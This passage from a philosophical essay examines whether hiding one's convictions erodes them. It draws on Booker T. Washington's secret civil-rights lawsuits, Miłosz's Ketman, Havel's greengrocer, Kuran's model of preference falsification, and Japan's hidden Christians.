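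By December 1911 Du Bois was much harsher. In *The Sin Against the Holy Ghost*, Du Bois (1911) attacked the idea that a man may say things he doesn't believe whenever his position seems to require it. He wrote that white society was offering Black Americans money and applause to lie about their ambitions and feelings. He predicted that honest sympathisers would see no reason to help people who said they had nothing to complain about. When somebody then took them aside and explained that "we are just lying to appease our enemies and keep our jobs", the sympathisers would feel contempt and suspect that people who lied about this would lie about other things. The liars would also suffer "lack of faith in one's self". Du Bois asked what Black man who preached contentment did not "in his heart despise himself for doing it".

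Howells's praise suggests that the first of these predictions was right. He wished Washington well, but the deception meant for Washington's enemies misled him into thinking that Black Americans could wait for the vote. The prediction about suspicion is much like Augustine's, and it too concerns only what other people think of the liar.

Du Bois is less clear about the liars themselves. A man who despises himself for preaching contentment knows that he isn't contented. He feels that he has violated his values, as Peter did, and probably still holds them. But "lack of faith in one's self" could also describe a man who no longer knows whether he is contented. Du Bois seems to have had the first man in mind, while the self-knowledge claim is about the second.

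### Boxill's argument

The philosopher Bernard Boxill defends a version of this claim in *Self-Respect and Protest* (Boxill, 1976). In his account, Washington and Du Bois agreed that protest could sometimes improve things, but disagreed about whether people who could do nothing to end an injustice themselves showed self-respect by protesting it. Washington thought such protest was an appeal for sympathy, and that it was better to keep quiet and wait for an opportunity. Du Bois saw a "paradox" in asking people to have self-respect while silently accepting an inferior civic position. Boxill sides with Du Bois and argues that people have reason to protest partly "to know themselves as self-respecting".

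Self-respect in this debate means appreciating that one is the moral equal of other people and entitled to be treated accordingly. Vasanthakumar (2026), in *Repairing Self-Respect*, separates this from a second kind, which comes from living up to the standards one has set for oneself. Boxill's argument concerns the first kind and goes roughly as follows:

1. People who respect themselves care about their self-respect, so they want to know that they have it.
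2. Knowing this takes evidence.
3. Convincing servility is evidence that a person is servile, even for the person who is putting it on.
4. Open protest is evidence that a person believes they have rights.
5. So self-respecting people have a reason to protest, even when protest will change nothing.

The first step isn't true of everything people care about. Most parents never ask themselves whether they love their children, and a parent who kept checking would seem less secure than the others. But people find it harder to take their self-respect for granted when their whole society is organised to deny that they deserve it. Vasanthakumar points out that oppressed people often keep suspecting that something is wrong with them even when they know better. They would therefore have good reason to want to know whether they respect themselves.

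One might object to the second step that people don't usually need evidence about their own minds. This works well for opinions. Washington didn't have to study his behaviour to know that he opposed the grandfather clause, and he couldn't have planned the deception without knowing what he was hiding. But self-respect also involves feelings and how a person would behave if tested, and people can be badly wrong about both. Vasanthakumar discusses the philosopher Robin Dillon's example of a committed feminist who rejects conventional standards of female beauty but is still disgusted by her own body. She can report her beliefs accurately and still not know how far she respects herself.

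The third step is the most doubtful. A convincing performance of servility is evidence of real servility to people who see nothing else. But the performer also knows about the anger he suppressed and the letter he wrote that evening under a false name, so to him, convincing people may only show that he performs well.

Still, a person's belief that he was only pretending to submit can't settle the matter. Someone who had really given in would also like to believe that, and might remember a few moments of anger to support it. Stronger evidence would be acts that a servile person would be unlikely to perform, especially those that involve risk or sacrifice and that nobody else sees.

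Washington's lawsuits are evidence of this kind. He spent his own money on them and risked his school and perhaps his life. In one respect they are better evidence than protest, because someone who protests before an admiring crowd may want the applause, while Washington got no credit for the lawsuits and much abuse for seeming to do nothing. They very clearly meet the second mark of holding a value, which is acting on it unobserved.

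A person can oppose disfranchisement and still lack self-respect. A rich patron, for example, can pay to defend other people's rights out of generosity without claiming any for himself. Giles claimed in court that Alabama owed him a vote. Washington's payments show that he thought Giles was right, but they leave some doubt about whether he could have made the same claim for himself directly to a white man.

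Du Bois wouldn't have accepted the lawsuits as an answer either. According to Boxill, he maintained that people who fail to express their outrage openly will eventually lose their self-respect "however assiduously" they work against the injustice. Secret resistance would therefore not protect them. But Boxill's point about evidence doesn't support this prediction. If someone needs only to know that they respect themselves, private evidence should be enough.

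Washington would have rejected the fourth step. He thought that when people could do nothing but protest, their protest showed they were relying on the sympathy of others. If so, it might be evidence of servility. Du Bois denied that protest is an appeal for sympathy, and he seems right about at least some protests. A person who says "You owe me this" isn't begging, even if nobody is going to give them what they're owed. But a protest can also be a plea, and it may be hard for an observer to tell a demand from a plea.

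Even if all the steps held, the conclusion would give people only a reason to protest, which a threat of lynching could easily outweigh. It also wouldn't show that silent people lack self-respect, since they might have it without being able to prove it to themselves. They would then fail only the fourth mark. Crooked Timber's *Self-respect, justice and black resistance* (2020) presents a version that doesn't depend on evidence. Oppression can make people doubt that they are anyone's equal, and demanding justice lets them affirm their equality and keep their self-respect healthy, even when there is no sign of justice coming. This may be the more persuasive argument. Psychologists could in principle check its claim that protest helps to maintain self-respect.

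### Whether self-respect requires protest

Washington did not reject protest altogether. *Booker T. Washington Versus W. E. B. Du Bois* quotes him as saying that every race should be "swift to protest against injustice" but never "content with mere protests". His case for keeping quiet has some force, because a person who bears an insult calmly may be too sure of their own worth to be much troubled by it. Vasanthakumar also observes that calm can look more like self-respect than protest does.

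However, this defends only reticence. It explains why a self-respecting man might say nothing about the loss of the vote, but not why he should tell white audiences that Black people felt no resentment, since a stoic can stay silent without claiming to be happy. A defence of what Washington told those audiences has to appeal to the danger he was in and the good he hoped to do.

Some philosophers go further than Boxill and say that oppressed people owe it to themselves to resist, an idea that descends from Kant's view that people have duties to themselves. In *Servility and self-respect*, first published in 1973, Hill (2012) asks what could be wrong with an "Uncle Tom", a Black man who defers to white people, if he sacrifices only his own interests. Hill has some sympathy with the Kantian answer that the man violates a duty to himself. In *Other Regarding Aspects of the Duty of Self Respect*,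 Vasanthakumar (2023) describes a more recent argument by Carol Hay, which starts from a woman who doesn't confront the fairground workers who have sexually harassed her. Hay argues that harassment supports norms that undermine women's autonomy, so self-respecting women have a duty to resist those norms, although other considerations can outweigh it.

Serene Khader denies that people have a duty to themselves to resist. In one of her examples, which Vasanthakumar's 2026 paper discusses, a lawyer who is a woman of colour takes on menial office tasks without complaint. She may be indignant but stay silent because she is trying to build the kind of legal practice she has always wanted, even though she looks as if she doesn't know her own worth. Vasanthakumar calls this compromised self-respect, because the lawyer gives up some of the respect due to her as an equal to be the person she wants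 to be.

Washington fits this description well. He put up with treatment that denied his equality because he wanted to run a great school and to see Black Southerners educated. If Khader is right, we can infer little about his self-respect from his deference. But Vasanthakumar warns that people who make such compromises can misjudge their own part in them, either by blaming themselves for everything or by deciding they had no choice at all. The second mistake would have been tempting for Washington, because he often had almost no choice.

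In *Self-Respect and Self-Segregation*, Basevich objects to philosophers who keep telling victims what to do. Her main example is a Black person in the segregated South who steps off the pavement to let a white person pass, knowing that refusing could mean death. Many Kantians would excuse this, but Basevich argues that it has positive moral worth, because there is nothing obviously good about provoking someone who may kill you. She also argues that people have a right to avoid demeaning confrontations.

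But she thinks the person who steps aside is still harmed. They may remain unsure whether they asserted their worth, and may torment themselves thinking they could have done more. Over time, she says, they can become cynical and apathetic. She agrees with Boxill that the doubt he describes is real, but she disagrees about the remedy, because she thinks people who are resolved to prove themselves to hostile white people can suffer the same injury. Her remedy, taken from Du Bois's writings of 1934 and later, is for Black people to spend more of their lives among themselves, in communities that shelter them, and especially their children, from contempt.

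By then Du Bois was defending voluntary separation against his former colleagues, and one critic said that he had ended up roughly where Washington had started. Basevich's argument applies only partly to Washington, because it defends people who avoid humiliating encounters, and Washington often sought them out. He travelled the country speaking to white audiences who expected him to be humble and amusing, because he needed their money and good opinion.

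### Speaking freely among themselves

The political scientist James C. Scott offers a more hopeful picture in *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990). He compared slaves, serfs, low-caste Indians and other subordinate groups, and found that what they said in front of their rulers was often very different from what they said among themselves. He called the first the public transcript and the second the hidden transcript. People who bowed to a landlord in the morning might mock him in the evening, and Scott thought observers had repeatedly mistaken the bowing for consent. He also found that people slipped disguised criticism into public life through jokes, songs, rumours and folk tales.

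If Scott is right, people can feign servility convincingly without becoming uncertain about themselves, because they give each other evidence that they are pretending. A woman who laughs with her friends about fooling her mistress that afternoon has witnesses to the pretence. This answers Boxill's third step for people who have no lawsuits to remember. It also suggests why isolation is dangerous. Scott's hidden transcript depends on places where people can meet out of their rulers' hearing, and someone without such a place has only their own word that they are pretending.

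In his own book, Du Bois describes the Black church as the social centre of Black life and the expression of a people's "inner ethical life". He says that as the abolition movement grew, slaves sometimes dared to sing that they would rather be in their graves than be slaves. Yet he also thought that Christian teaching about patience had earlier helped to make many slaves submissive, so what people said among themselves didn't always preserve resistance.

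Washington also used disguised criticism. Alabama Heritage recounts his joke that Black Southerners liked to sing "Give me Jesus and you take all the rest", and that the white man had taken them at their word. White audiences could laugh without noticing that the joke accused them of theft.

But he was less protected than the people Scott describes, because he hid so much from other Black people. Only a few associates knew about the lawsuits. The editors who condemned him over the lynch mob were on his side, and he had to let them think badly of him. He could confide in some people, including his secretary and the lawyers, but they all depended on him to some extent, so they were probably not the most likely to tell him if he was starting to believe his own speeches.

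### Whether he lost sight of his purposes

Louis Harlan, whose standard two-volume biography of Washington appeared in 1972 and 1983, knew Washington's secret activities better than almost anyone. According to First Things' *The Return of Booker T. Washington*, he concluded that the racial climate had forced Washington "to wear a mask" of acceptance. He also thought Washington had lost something by wearing it. Harlan compared him to a performer of "Jump Jim Crow", a song-and-dance act in which white entertainers caricatured Black people, and said, in a phrase Norrell quotes, that he "seemed to lose sight of the original purposes of his dance". Hahn says that the best Harlan could find at Washington's core was a drive for personal power.

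Harlan's charge differs from Boxill's worry. A man who loses sight of his purposes in this way comes to want the influence he gained by acting for its own sake, though he may still know that he is acting and hasn't come to believe that he is inferior. Washington needed the goodwill of powerful white people to protect his school and his other work, and he needed to be seen as the leader of Black Americans to keep that goodwill. A person in that position can easily start treating every threat to his influence as a threat to the cause.

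There is some evidence that Washington's circle came to deceive Black readers about what other Black people thought of him. In the chapter on Washington in *The Souls of Black Folk*, Du Bois warned that "the hushing of the criticism of honest opponents is a dangerous thing." He later came to believe that somebody was paying Black newspapers not to attack Washington. His reasons, in a document from the National Humanities Center, included the papers' "suspicious unanimity" in praising Washington and an office at Tuskegee, under Washington's secretary, that supplied several of them with the same articles at the same time. If Du Bois was right, it is hard to call this deception protective, because white supremacists weren't threatening Washington through those readers.

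Washington also told at least one lie unrelated to race. According to American Heritage, he knew he was born in 1856, but in 1899 he began giving his birth year as about 1858 or 1859. This is weak evidence that his secret work had made him dishonest, because it was a small vanity and many people who have never hidden a conviction also lie about their age.

Robert Norrell, who published his own biography of Washington in 2009, thinks Harlan was seriously unfair. He argues that historians since the 1960s have judged Washington by the standards of the later civil rights movement and ignored the danger he was in. He cites Washington's public protests against lynching, unfair voting rules and segregated housing as evidence that Washington's aims never changed. Hahn doubts that the two biographers disagree so much and calls their differences "matters of emphasis". He also thinks Washington's work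 behind the scenes achieved little if anything, and he would stress "failure" in Norrell's description of Washington as "a heroic failure".

Hahn's verdict doesn't support Harlan's, though, because someone can pursue a purpose faithfully for twenty years and fail. The Supreme Court's decision against Giles isn't evidence of what Washington wanted.

Du Bois's career offers a rough idea of what open protest would have done to a man in Washington's position. Du Bois taught in Atlanta from 1897 to 1910 and published his criticisms while living there. He kept his job, although Brown says the controversies caused the university's trustees long periods of trouble. So a Black man in the Deep South could say a good deal more than Washington did. But Du Bois didn't run a school in rural Alabama whose survival depended on the tolerance of the white people around it, and if a mob had come for Washington,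 hundreds of students might have suffered too.

Two episodes from the end of Washington's life suggest different conclusions. Du Bois describes the first in the late essay that Brown introduces and thinks was written in 1935. About two months before his death, Washington was travelling by train in a section he had paid for when a white man announced that he would not sit with him. Washington got up slowly and moved to the empty dining car, then stood in the vestibule while the staff served meals. Du Bois comments that at some point "such sacrifice becomes cowardice", though he also grants in the essay that both sides of the old quarrel had "essential honesty of purpose".

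The second is Washington's last statement on race relations, which Alabama Heritage quotes. He rejected segregation as unjust and unnecessary, and said it had embittered Black people and harmed the "moral fibre" of white people. This was much blunter than the Atlanta speech. Hahn suggests that he may have been responding to his critics or trying to save his position as leader, so the statement doesn't prove what he had believed all along. But he had paid for lawsuits against segregation years earlier, when he could gain nothing by it, and the simplest explanation is that he had never accepted segregation.

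The train journey is harder to interpret. Washington was ill, and a scene could have turned violent. He may have made the same calculation he had been making since 1895, or he may have given way so often that he no longer calculated. Du Bois couldn't tell which, and Washington may not have been certain himself.

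## Concealed dissent under communist rule

The communist governments that took power in Eastern Europe after the Second World War wanted their writers and teachers to seem convinced, whereas white Southerners had been content if Booker T. Washington seemed resigned. The Polish poet Czesław Miłosz served one of these governments as a diplomat in the United States and France until he defected in 1951. Two years later he published a book about how people lived with this demand. Miłosz had come to know the work of Du Bois, Washington's chief critic, in America. Mikanowski (2024), in *Captive Minds*, thinks he was probably influenced by Du Bois's idea of "double consciousness", the sense of always seeing oneself through other people's eyes.

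### Miłosz on acting

Miłosz (1953), in *The Captive Mind*, says that educated people in these countries dealt with the contradictions in their minds by becoming actors. They performed in the office, in the street and even at home. They weighed every word, because a smile at the wrong moment or a taste for certain neckties could arouse suspicion. When they visited the West, they were shocked at how relaxed porters and taxi drivers were.

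Miłosz called this acting Ketman, a word he found in a book by the nineteenth-century French diplomat Arthur de Gobineau. Gobineau used it for the way religious dissenters in Persia hid their beliefs. *A Wretched Subjectivity* (Jissov, 2021) quotes his claim that a believer under suspicion must perform rites he thinks worthless and even falsify his own books. Jissov objects that this repeats an old European prejudice about the dishonest East, and Gobineau was a poor guide to Islam. According to Mikanowski, most schools of Islamic law allow believers to conceal their faith under duress, and Shi'ite thought makes it a duty when it protects other believers. Jurists cite a verse of the Koran that excuses anyone "who is forced while his heart is still at peace in belief", and the Priscillianists defended their own lies in much the same way.

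Many of the Poles who practised Ketman accepted a good deal of communism but secretly rejected some part of it, such as the official theory of art. Miłosz thought Ketman let them doubt and obey at the same time without losing their honour. But Brewminate's *Ketman and Doublethink* also quotes his remark that someone who has played a part for years "grows into it so closely" that he can't tell his real self from the one he puts on. Miłosz adds that even close friends end up talking to each other in Party slogans. Boxill had argued that pretenders lack evidence of what they really are, and Miłosz believed he had seen the resulting confusion among people he knew.

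In a 1951 talk, translated by Mikanowski, Miłosz suggested that a person comes to love his Ketman, and then the "New Faith", Miłosz's name for communist doctrine, because without it he could no longer practise Ketman. Suppose a museum curator secretly admires abstract painting and spends years getting it past the censors. Outwitting them becomes what the curator does best and is proudest of. If the censors vanished, anybody could hang an abstract painting. The curator still admires abstract painting but may now be less eager to see the censors go. None of the four claims in the erosion objection quite covers this case, because the curator neither believes the pretence nor forgets that it is one.

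It is hard to say how often either of these things happened. Friends who talked in slogans at home may have lost themselves in the role, but they may also have suspected that a neighbour was listening, or that Miłosz would repeat what they said. Communism also changed minds in other ways. Miłosz says that the pressure of the state was nothing compared with "the pressure of a convincing argument", and that writers feared less for their safety than for the significance of their work, which they thought would have none if it departed from the official line. If a writer came round to communism after years of pretending, the arguments may have persuaded him, and he would have heard them whether he pretended or not.

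The historian of ideas Andrzej Walicki, in Partisan Review (1999), thinks Ketman was disguised resistance and that it is a mistake to read it as a road to mental captivity. In his view, the people who practised it kept a separate identity and enjoyed fooling their rulers. Miłosz used a different image for people who really converted, a pill in a Polish novel that makes people serenely indifferent to the army approaching their country. Polish émigrés, by contrast, dismissed Ketman as a grand name for giving in, and some suspected Miłosz of excusing his own work for the regime.

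Miłosz's career fits Walicki's reading better than the remark about growing into a role. In January 1951, just before he left Poland, he read a translation of an American poem to an audience of young communists in Warsaw. A cruel slave overseer in the poem goes down to hell and plays dice with the devil, and the audience warmly applauded what they took to be an attack on America. Miłosz later called this his "last calculation". He defected within weeks, so he still knew what he thought after years of official service. But he can't have been typical, because a man who had fully grown into the role would not have defected and written a book about it.

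### Havel's greengrocer

By the 1970s the authorities mostly settled for ritual. Walicki cites the philosopher Ernest Gellner's observation that mass murder under Stalin did not undermine people's faith in communism, but the squalor of the Brezhnev years did. Václav Havel, a Czech playwright who later became president, describes this later period in *The Power of the Powerless* (1978). He imagines a greengrocer who puts up a sign reading "Workers of the world, unite!" among the onions and carrots. Head office sent the sign with the vegetables. The greengrocer has put up such signs for years, and there could be trouble if he stopped.

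Havel says the greengrocer is indifferent to the meaning of the slogan he displays. He isn't lying in the sense used so far, because passers-by don't take the slogan for his opinion and he doesn't want them to. According to Havel, they take it as a sign that he is obedient and can be relied on, which is true. Havel still calls this "living within a lie", by which he means going along with a public pretence, whether or not one believes it. If the greengrocer deceives anyone, it is himself, which Kant would have called an inner lie. He would be ashamed to display the words "I am afraid and therefore unquestioningly obedient". With the official slogan, he can ask what is wrong with the workers of the world uniting, and so avoid noticing that he is afraid.

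Havel objects mainly to the sign's effect on other people. Nobody reads it, but everyone notices that such signs are everywhere and learns from this what the authorities expect. A woman who walks past the greengrocer's sign without seeing it may have hung a similar one in her office corridor an hour earlier. Each makes it harder for the other to refuse. Havel concludes that both people are victims of the system as well as its instruments.

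Suppose the greengrocer secretly detests the regime. His sign still adds as much to the general display as an indifferent man's would. After thirty years he may detest the regime as firmly as ever, but he has also spent those years helping to keep his neighbours obedient. If he wants a country where nobody has to put up such signs, his conduct has worked against what he wants. His value hasn't eroded, so his case is closer to Williams's worry that a person can become a channel for projects he rejects.

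Havel is more pessimistic about people who hide their views in order to rise. He says that anyone with an independent will must mask it to enter the hierarchy. When such people try to use their position, the system either expels them or gradually wears them down until they are almost indistinguishable from their predecessors. This is a serious warning for officials who say yes to a superior in the hope of doing some good later. Havel's examples are Gustáv Husák and Władysław Gomułka, whose parties imprisoned them in the 1950s and who later led those parties. But power also changes people, and it may explain these two careers better than years of pretending.

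Havel was much more hopeful about ordinary people. He thought a "hidden sphere" lay under the life of lies, in which people still wanted dignity and truth, because nobody can be alienated from himself unless there is something in him to alienate. This argument shows at most that something was there to begin with. His better evidence is the trial of some young musicians connected with a rock group, the Plastic People of the Universe. They had no political past and could have conformed comfortably, but they wanted to play the music they liked. The trial brought together people of very different views, who later launched the human rights declaration Charter 77, although they were virtually certain the authorities would punish them.

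### The avowal claim

Havel also imagines a rebellion in which the greengrocer stops putting up signs, says what he thinks at meetings, and so recovers his "suppressed identity and dignity". The avowal claim goes further, because on that view someone who isn't ready to stand by a value before others does not fully hold it.

Cheshire Calhoun's article "Standing for Something" (1995) supplies an argument for a claim of this kind. She thinks philosophers have usually treated integrity as a relation people have to themselves, whether as inner unity, loyalty to one's identity or keeping one's hands clean. According to Weithman's (1995) review, Calhoun instead holds that people of integrity act as members of a community in which everyone is trying to work out what it is best to do. Their best judgements matter to the others, who face the same decisions. Integrity therefore includes standing by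 one's judgement before them, and it is a virtue partly because this contributes to the common effort.

A person who hides a conviction withholds something that other people could use. This is a better reason to state one's convictions openly than Augustine's appeal to the martyrs, since it doesn't depend on a religious duty to confess. On Calhoun's account, someone could have no inner conflict and be loyal to every commitment, yet still fall short of integrity.

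Weithman asks who belongs to the community. Calhoun's examples include Galileo and Luther, whose judgements still matter to people centuries later. Most people would have to deceive themselves to think their own judgements matter as much, and this self-importance would itself be a failure of integrity.

Suppose the greengrocer who detests the regime says nothing in the shop but tells six friends every Sunday exactly what he thinks. The friends are trying to decide how to live under the regime, and they argue back. A secret policeman who asks for his opinion isn't deliberating with him. If Calhoun's community consists of people who are working out together what to do, the greengrocer stands by his judgement before the whole community, and candour in a trusted circle is enough for integrity. Scott found that subordinate groups had preserved their own views in much this way.

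But the woman from the office is deliberating too, perhaps about whether to hang up her own sign next year, and it would help her to know that the greengrocer hates his. He can't safely tell her, because she might report him, yet she has done nothing to lose her claim to his honesty. On Calhoun's reasoning, she needs his judgement as much as his friends do. The circle's Sunday meetings are therefore not quite enough, because they do nothing for her or the many other people in her position. Still, it would be harsh to say that he lacks integrity, since she couldn't reasonably expect him to risk his livelihood for her benefit.

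Weithman also points out that people may disagree with Calhoun about which community counts. A Polish writer might think that he owes his real opinions to his friends but not to the Writers' Union. If the Union is in fact his community, he fails by keeping quiet there, but he also fails by speaking up, because that goes against his own judgement about where his opinions matter. Weithman finds this less troubling than it sounds, because he doubts that standing by one's judgement is a virtue unless the judgement is true. A sincere Stalinist who denounces a colleague at a meeting stands by his judgement as openly as any dissident. Integrity must therefore require more than openness, for much the same reason that the car salesman's inner unity wasn't enough.

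In *Conscience and Conviction* (2012), Kimberley Brownlee argues that a conviction is conscientious only if the person is willing to communicate it to others and bear the risks of doing so. Someone who sincerely thinks a practice is wrong thinks it is wrong for others too, so they have a reason to raise it with other people. Brownlee concludes that open civil disobedience has a better claim to be conscientious than private refusal.

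This seems right about a man who would avow his beliefs only once it was safe, but less convincing when silence protects someone else. When Havel's greengrocer rebels, he loses his post as manager, part of his pay and his hopes of a holiday in Bulgaria, and his children may lose their chance of higher education. A father could be willing to bear every risk to himself and still refuse to put his children's education at risk. People can also run serious risks for a conviction without announcing it, as Washington did when he paid for his lawsuits. The fifth mark of holding a value, readiness to avow it, is therefore better measured by what someone would give up for the value than by whether they have spoken. Brownlee's condition also needs an answer to Weithman's question. A poem that friends pass around in typescript communicates a conviction, and the poet may go to prison for it, though most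 of the country never hears of the poem.

Hill argues in "Symbolic Protest and Calculated Silence" that it can be worth denouncing an evil even when this will change nothing, because people who do so dissociate themselves from it. Silence can sometimes do the same. A man who keeps his hands in his lap while everyone else at a meeting applauds has clearly dissociated himself. But where the authorities want silence, it looks the same as consent, and the silent person needs to do something else. A clerk who says nothing so that she can go on losing the files of people under investigation has not sided with the police. If she says nothing and processes the files as fast as her colleagues, it is hard to see how she has dissociated herself from anything, whatever she privately thinks. She may be waiting for a better moment to act, but this excuse gets weaker every year that she lets such moments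 pass.

### How convictions stay hidden

In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) tried to explain how most of a country can end up in the position of the greengrocer who detests the regime. He uses the term "preference falsification" for publicly expressing a political preference different from the one a person would express in a secret ballot. In his model, people weigh their reputation against their integrity. They gain more from siding with a party the more supporters it has, but they suffer more the further their public preference is from what they really want. They ignore how their choice affects who governs, because one person has almost no influence.

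To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a person earns one point for each tenth of the population on the side he publicly supports, whether government or opposition. Someone with firm views earns five more for supporting the side he prefers. If nobody openly opposes the government, a firm opponent gets ten points for supporting it and five for opposing it, so he supports it. Once more than a quarter of the population has joined the opposition, he earns more by joining too. A firm supporter of the government switches once more than three quarters have joined, even though he still prefers the government.

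Everyone therefore has a threshold, the number of other people who must speak out before they will. Imagine ten people who all hate the government. Anna will speak even if nobody else has. The next person needs one other to have spoken, the next needs two, and so on up to the last, who needs nine. Once Anna speaks, the person with a threshold of one speaks too, then the person with a threshold of two, until all ten have spoken.

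If Anna's threshold rises from zero to one, she waits for somebody else to speak first. Everyone else is waiting too, so nobody speaks. If Anna's threshold stays at zero, but the person who needed five others to speak first now needs six, five people speak and five keep quiet. An observer might report that the country is united against its government when all ten speak, contented when nobody does, and evenly divided when five do. But all ten people hate the government just as much in each case.

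Kuran uses this kind of reasoning to explain why revolutions surprise even the people who lead them. Weeks before the Tsar fell in 1917, Lenin said in a speech in Switzerland that people his age would not live to see a revolution in Russia. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran's monarchy fell, the CIA judged him to be very secure. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* describes a computer model which suggests that the theory, with some refinements, can account for such rare but sweeping changes.

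The example also answers part of Weithman's worry about self-importance. What nine other people do depends on whether Anna speaks, even if she is no Luther. But she can't know this, because their thresholds are as well hidden as their opinions. The person with a threshold of nine will avow her conviction only after everyone else has, so by Brownlee's standard it hardly counts as conscientious, although she may hate the government as much as Anna does.

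### What was left in 1989

The fall of communist governments across Eastern Europe in 1989 surprised almost everyone. In a later article, *Now out of Never*, Kuran argues that East Europeans had hidden their dislike of communism so thoroughly that they misled everyone, including themselves, about whether an uprising could succeed. If he is right, many people remained opposed to communism through decades of pretended loyalty. This is good evidence against the crudest form of the habituation claim. If acting loyal reliably made people loyal, most people should have been willing to defend the regime after forty years of it, but few did.

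But the evidence is weaker than it first appears. Kuran's 1989 model treats private preferences as fixed, so it assumes rather than shows that people's convictions survived. It also implies that a regime's supporters will join the crowd once it is large enough. Kuran expects latecomers to describe themselves afterwards as long-standing opponents, so people's accounts of their earlier views are not very reliable. Some opponents had probably changed their reasons as well. A man who opposed communism in 1950 because it persecuted his church, and in 1989 because he was tired of shortages, has stayed an opponent without keeping his original value. The pressure to seem convinced had also eased long before 1989. Walicki thinks the intensely ideological period in Poland ended almost completely in 1956. Most of the pretending after that was probably more like the greengrocer's than the acting Miłosz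 described, so the survival of dissent until 1989 doesn't refute Miłosz.

Concealment may have damaged people's honesty more than their political convictions. Bonhoeffer died before anyone could see whether his habits of concealment would outlast the danger, but observers could see how people behaved after communism fell. MacIntyre quotes the philosopher Erazim Kohák, who wrote in 1992 about factory managers who reported inflated production figures to win bonuses while everything collapsed around them. Kohák says such a manager could not believe his figures but could not "just lie" either, so he refused to acknowledge any distinction between illusion and reality. Kohák thought this refusal had outlived the regime. "Though there is no one to deceive," he wrote, "deception has become a habit." MacIntyre also cites Richard Helms, a former head of the CIA, who said some Eastern Europeans could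 beat a lie detector at any time because they had spent their lives lying.

Kohák was writing an essay, not reporting a study, and he wrote it only three years after the revolutions, when many people still had reason to be careful. Helms was describing a skill, which someone can have without preferring to lie. The factory manager lied for money, not to protect a conviction, and Aristotle would have been less surprised by what became of him than by a similar change in a man who lied to save his friends. But one person might well have falsified figures at work, praised the Party at meetings and hidden a religious faith in the same week, and the habits formed by lying for bonuses may not have stayed separate from the rest.

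Kuran came to think that hidden views can disappear over time. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he argues that people who conceal an opinion also have to conceal the facts and arguments that support it. Those who formed the opinion before it became dangerous can remember the arguments. Younger people hear only the official side, and eventually they may see nothing to object to. On this account, someone who conceals a value can keep it for life and still fail to pass it on. Parents have a reason to let this happen, since a small child may repeat at school what the family says at home.

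Many of the people who demonstrated in 1989 had been born under communism, so the process had not gone very far. But conditions in Eastern Europe were fairly favourable to the survival of dissent. Communist rule there lasted only about forty years, so many grandparents remembered life before it, and Polish writers were reading Miłosz's banned book in copies brought from abroad. Young people could also form their own objections to the system from queuing for meat or trying to start a rock group. A religious doctrine is harder to recover because nobody can work out the words of a creed from living without it, so the hidden Christians of Japan had to pass theirs on in secret for more than two hundred years.

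## The hidden Christians of Japan

Christian families in Japan passed on their faith in secret for about seven generations, although Kuran warned that people who hide a conviction may fail to pass it on. When some of these Christians met a Catholic priest in 1865, they told him they shared his beliefs. Historians know roughly what the first missionaries taught, so they can check how far this claim was true.

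The Jesuit Francis Xavier brought Christianity to Japan in 1549. At its height the mission had about 300,000 believers and fewer than 150 clergy, according to *Secrecy and the Transmission of Tradition* (Nosco, 1993). The Tokugawa shogunate, Japan's military government, banned the religion in 1614 and had closed the country to nearly all foreigners by 1639. Thousands of Christians died for their faith, and the last priest probably died in 1644. As many as 150,000 believers went underground during the seventeenth century, most of them with little religious instruction.

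Every family had to register with a Buddhist temple and hold Buddhist funerals. Officials also made people tread on sacred images to identify Christians. Kawai's *The Transformation of Biblical Myths in Japan* says they did this every year. *The Ban on Christianity and the Secret Transmission of the Faith*, a history from Japan's tourism ministry (MLIT), says that hidden Christians survived mainly around Nagasaki after campaigns to detect them in the 1650s and 1660s.

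### A church without priests

The shortage of clergy turned out to help, because lay assistants had long taught, baptised and buried people in the priests' absence, often in private houses, and they carried on after the priests had gone. The government had grouped households in fives and made each group answer for its members, but Christians filled whole groups, and sometimes whole villages, with their own people. A leader from Urakami, near Nagasaki, who was arrested in 1856, described how his community divided the work. One man taught the holy days and the difference between right and wrong, another passed on announcements, and a third visited the faithful. Nosco says that leaders' duties usually overlapped, so that the community would not lose too much knowledge when one of them died.

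Believers chose sacred objects that looked like ordinary Buddhist ones, such as statues of the bodhisattva Kannon holding a child, which they used as images of Mary. On the island of Ikitsuki, small groups met each month and drew from a bag of sixteen wooden tablets, which an outsider would have taken for fortune-telling. Harrington explains in *The Kakure Kirishitan and Their Place in Japan's Religious Tradition* (1980) that fifteen of the tablets stood for the events in the lives of Jesus and Mary that Catholics meditate on when they say the rosary.

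The treading was harder to deal with. Catholics normally confess a grave sin to a priest, who pronounces God's forgiveness. In 1603, a bishop had published *Essentials of Contrition*, a short text on how to obtain forgiveness when no priest was available. Hidden Christians in several districts said its prayer after treading on an image or attending a Buddhist funeral. Nosco (2007), in *The Experiences of Christians During the Underground Years and Thereafter*, adds that they became skilled at evading questions about their faith.

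Unlike the Priscillianists, the hidden Christians agreed with Augustine that people who denied their faith had to repent. Their prayers are good evidence that they felt they had violated their faith. But Catholic teaching also expects penitents to intend not to repeat the sin, and people who knew that officials would return the next year to demand another denial could hardly intend that.

Kawai thinks this yearly round of denial and repentance shaped the whole religion, because people who had to sin in public every year needed a God who would put up with it. He also hypothesizes that the faith became harder to keep once the treading stopped, but he acknowledges that young Japanese people were losing interest in other traditional religions too.

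It is also unclear how many officials the treading fooled. Between 1698 and 1789 the authorities prosecuted no groups of Christians. In 1805 some villagers near Amakusa killed a cow and offered its meat and blood at a Buddhist altar, and the authorities then "discovered" about 5,200 Christians in four villages. Nosco finds it incredible that nobody had known about them. If he is right, the treading was often more like the greengrocer's sign than a successful deception. But the villagers couldn't rely on officials to leave them alone, because prosecutions had resumed in 1790.

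### What they had kept by 1865

On 17 March 1865 a French missionary, Bernard Petitjean, unlocked his church in Nagasaki for a group of twelve to fifteen people from Urakami. Three of the women knelt beside him and whispered, "The heart of all of us here is ..." One woman told him that Jesus was born in a stable and died on a cross for the salvation of souls. She said they were in the season of sorrow and asked Petitjean, who was seventeen days into Lent, whether he kept it too. Two months later a baptizer from another community tested the priests by asking whether they recognised the head of the Church in Rome and whether they had children.

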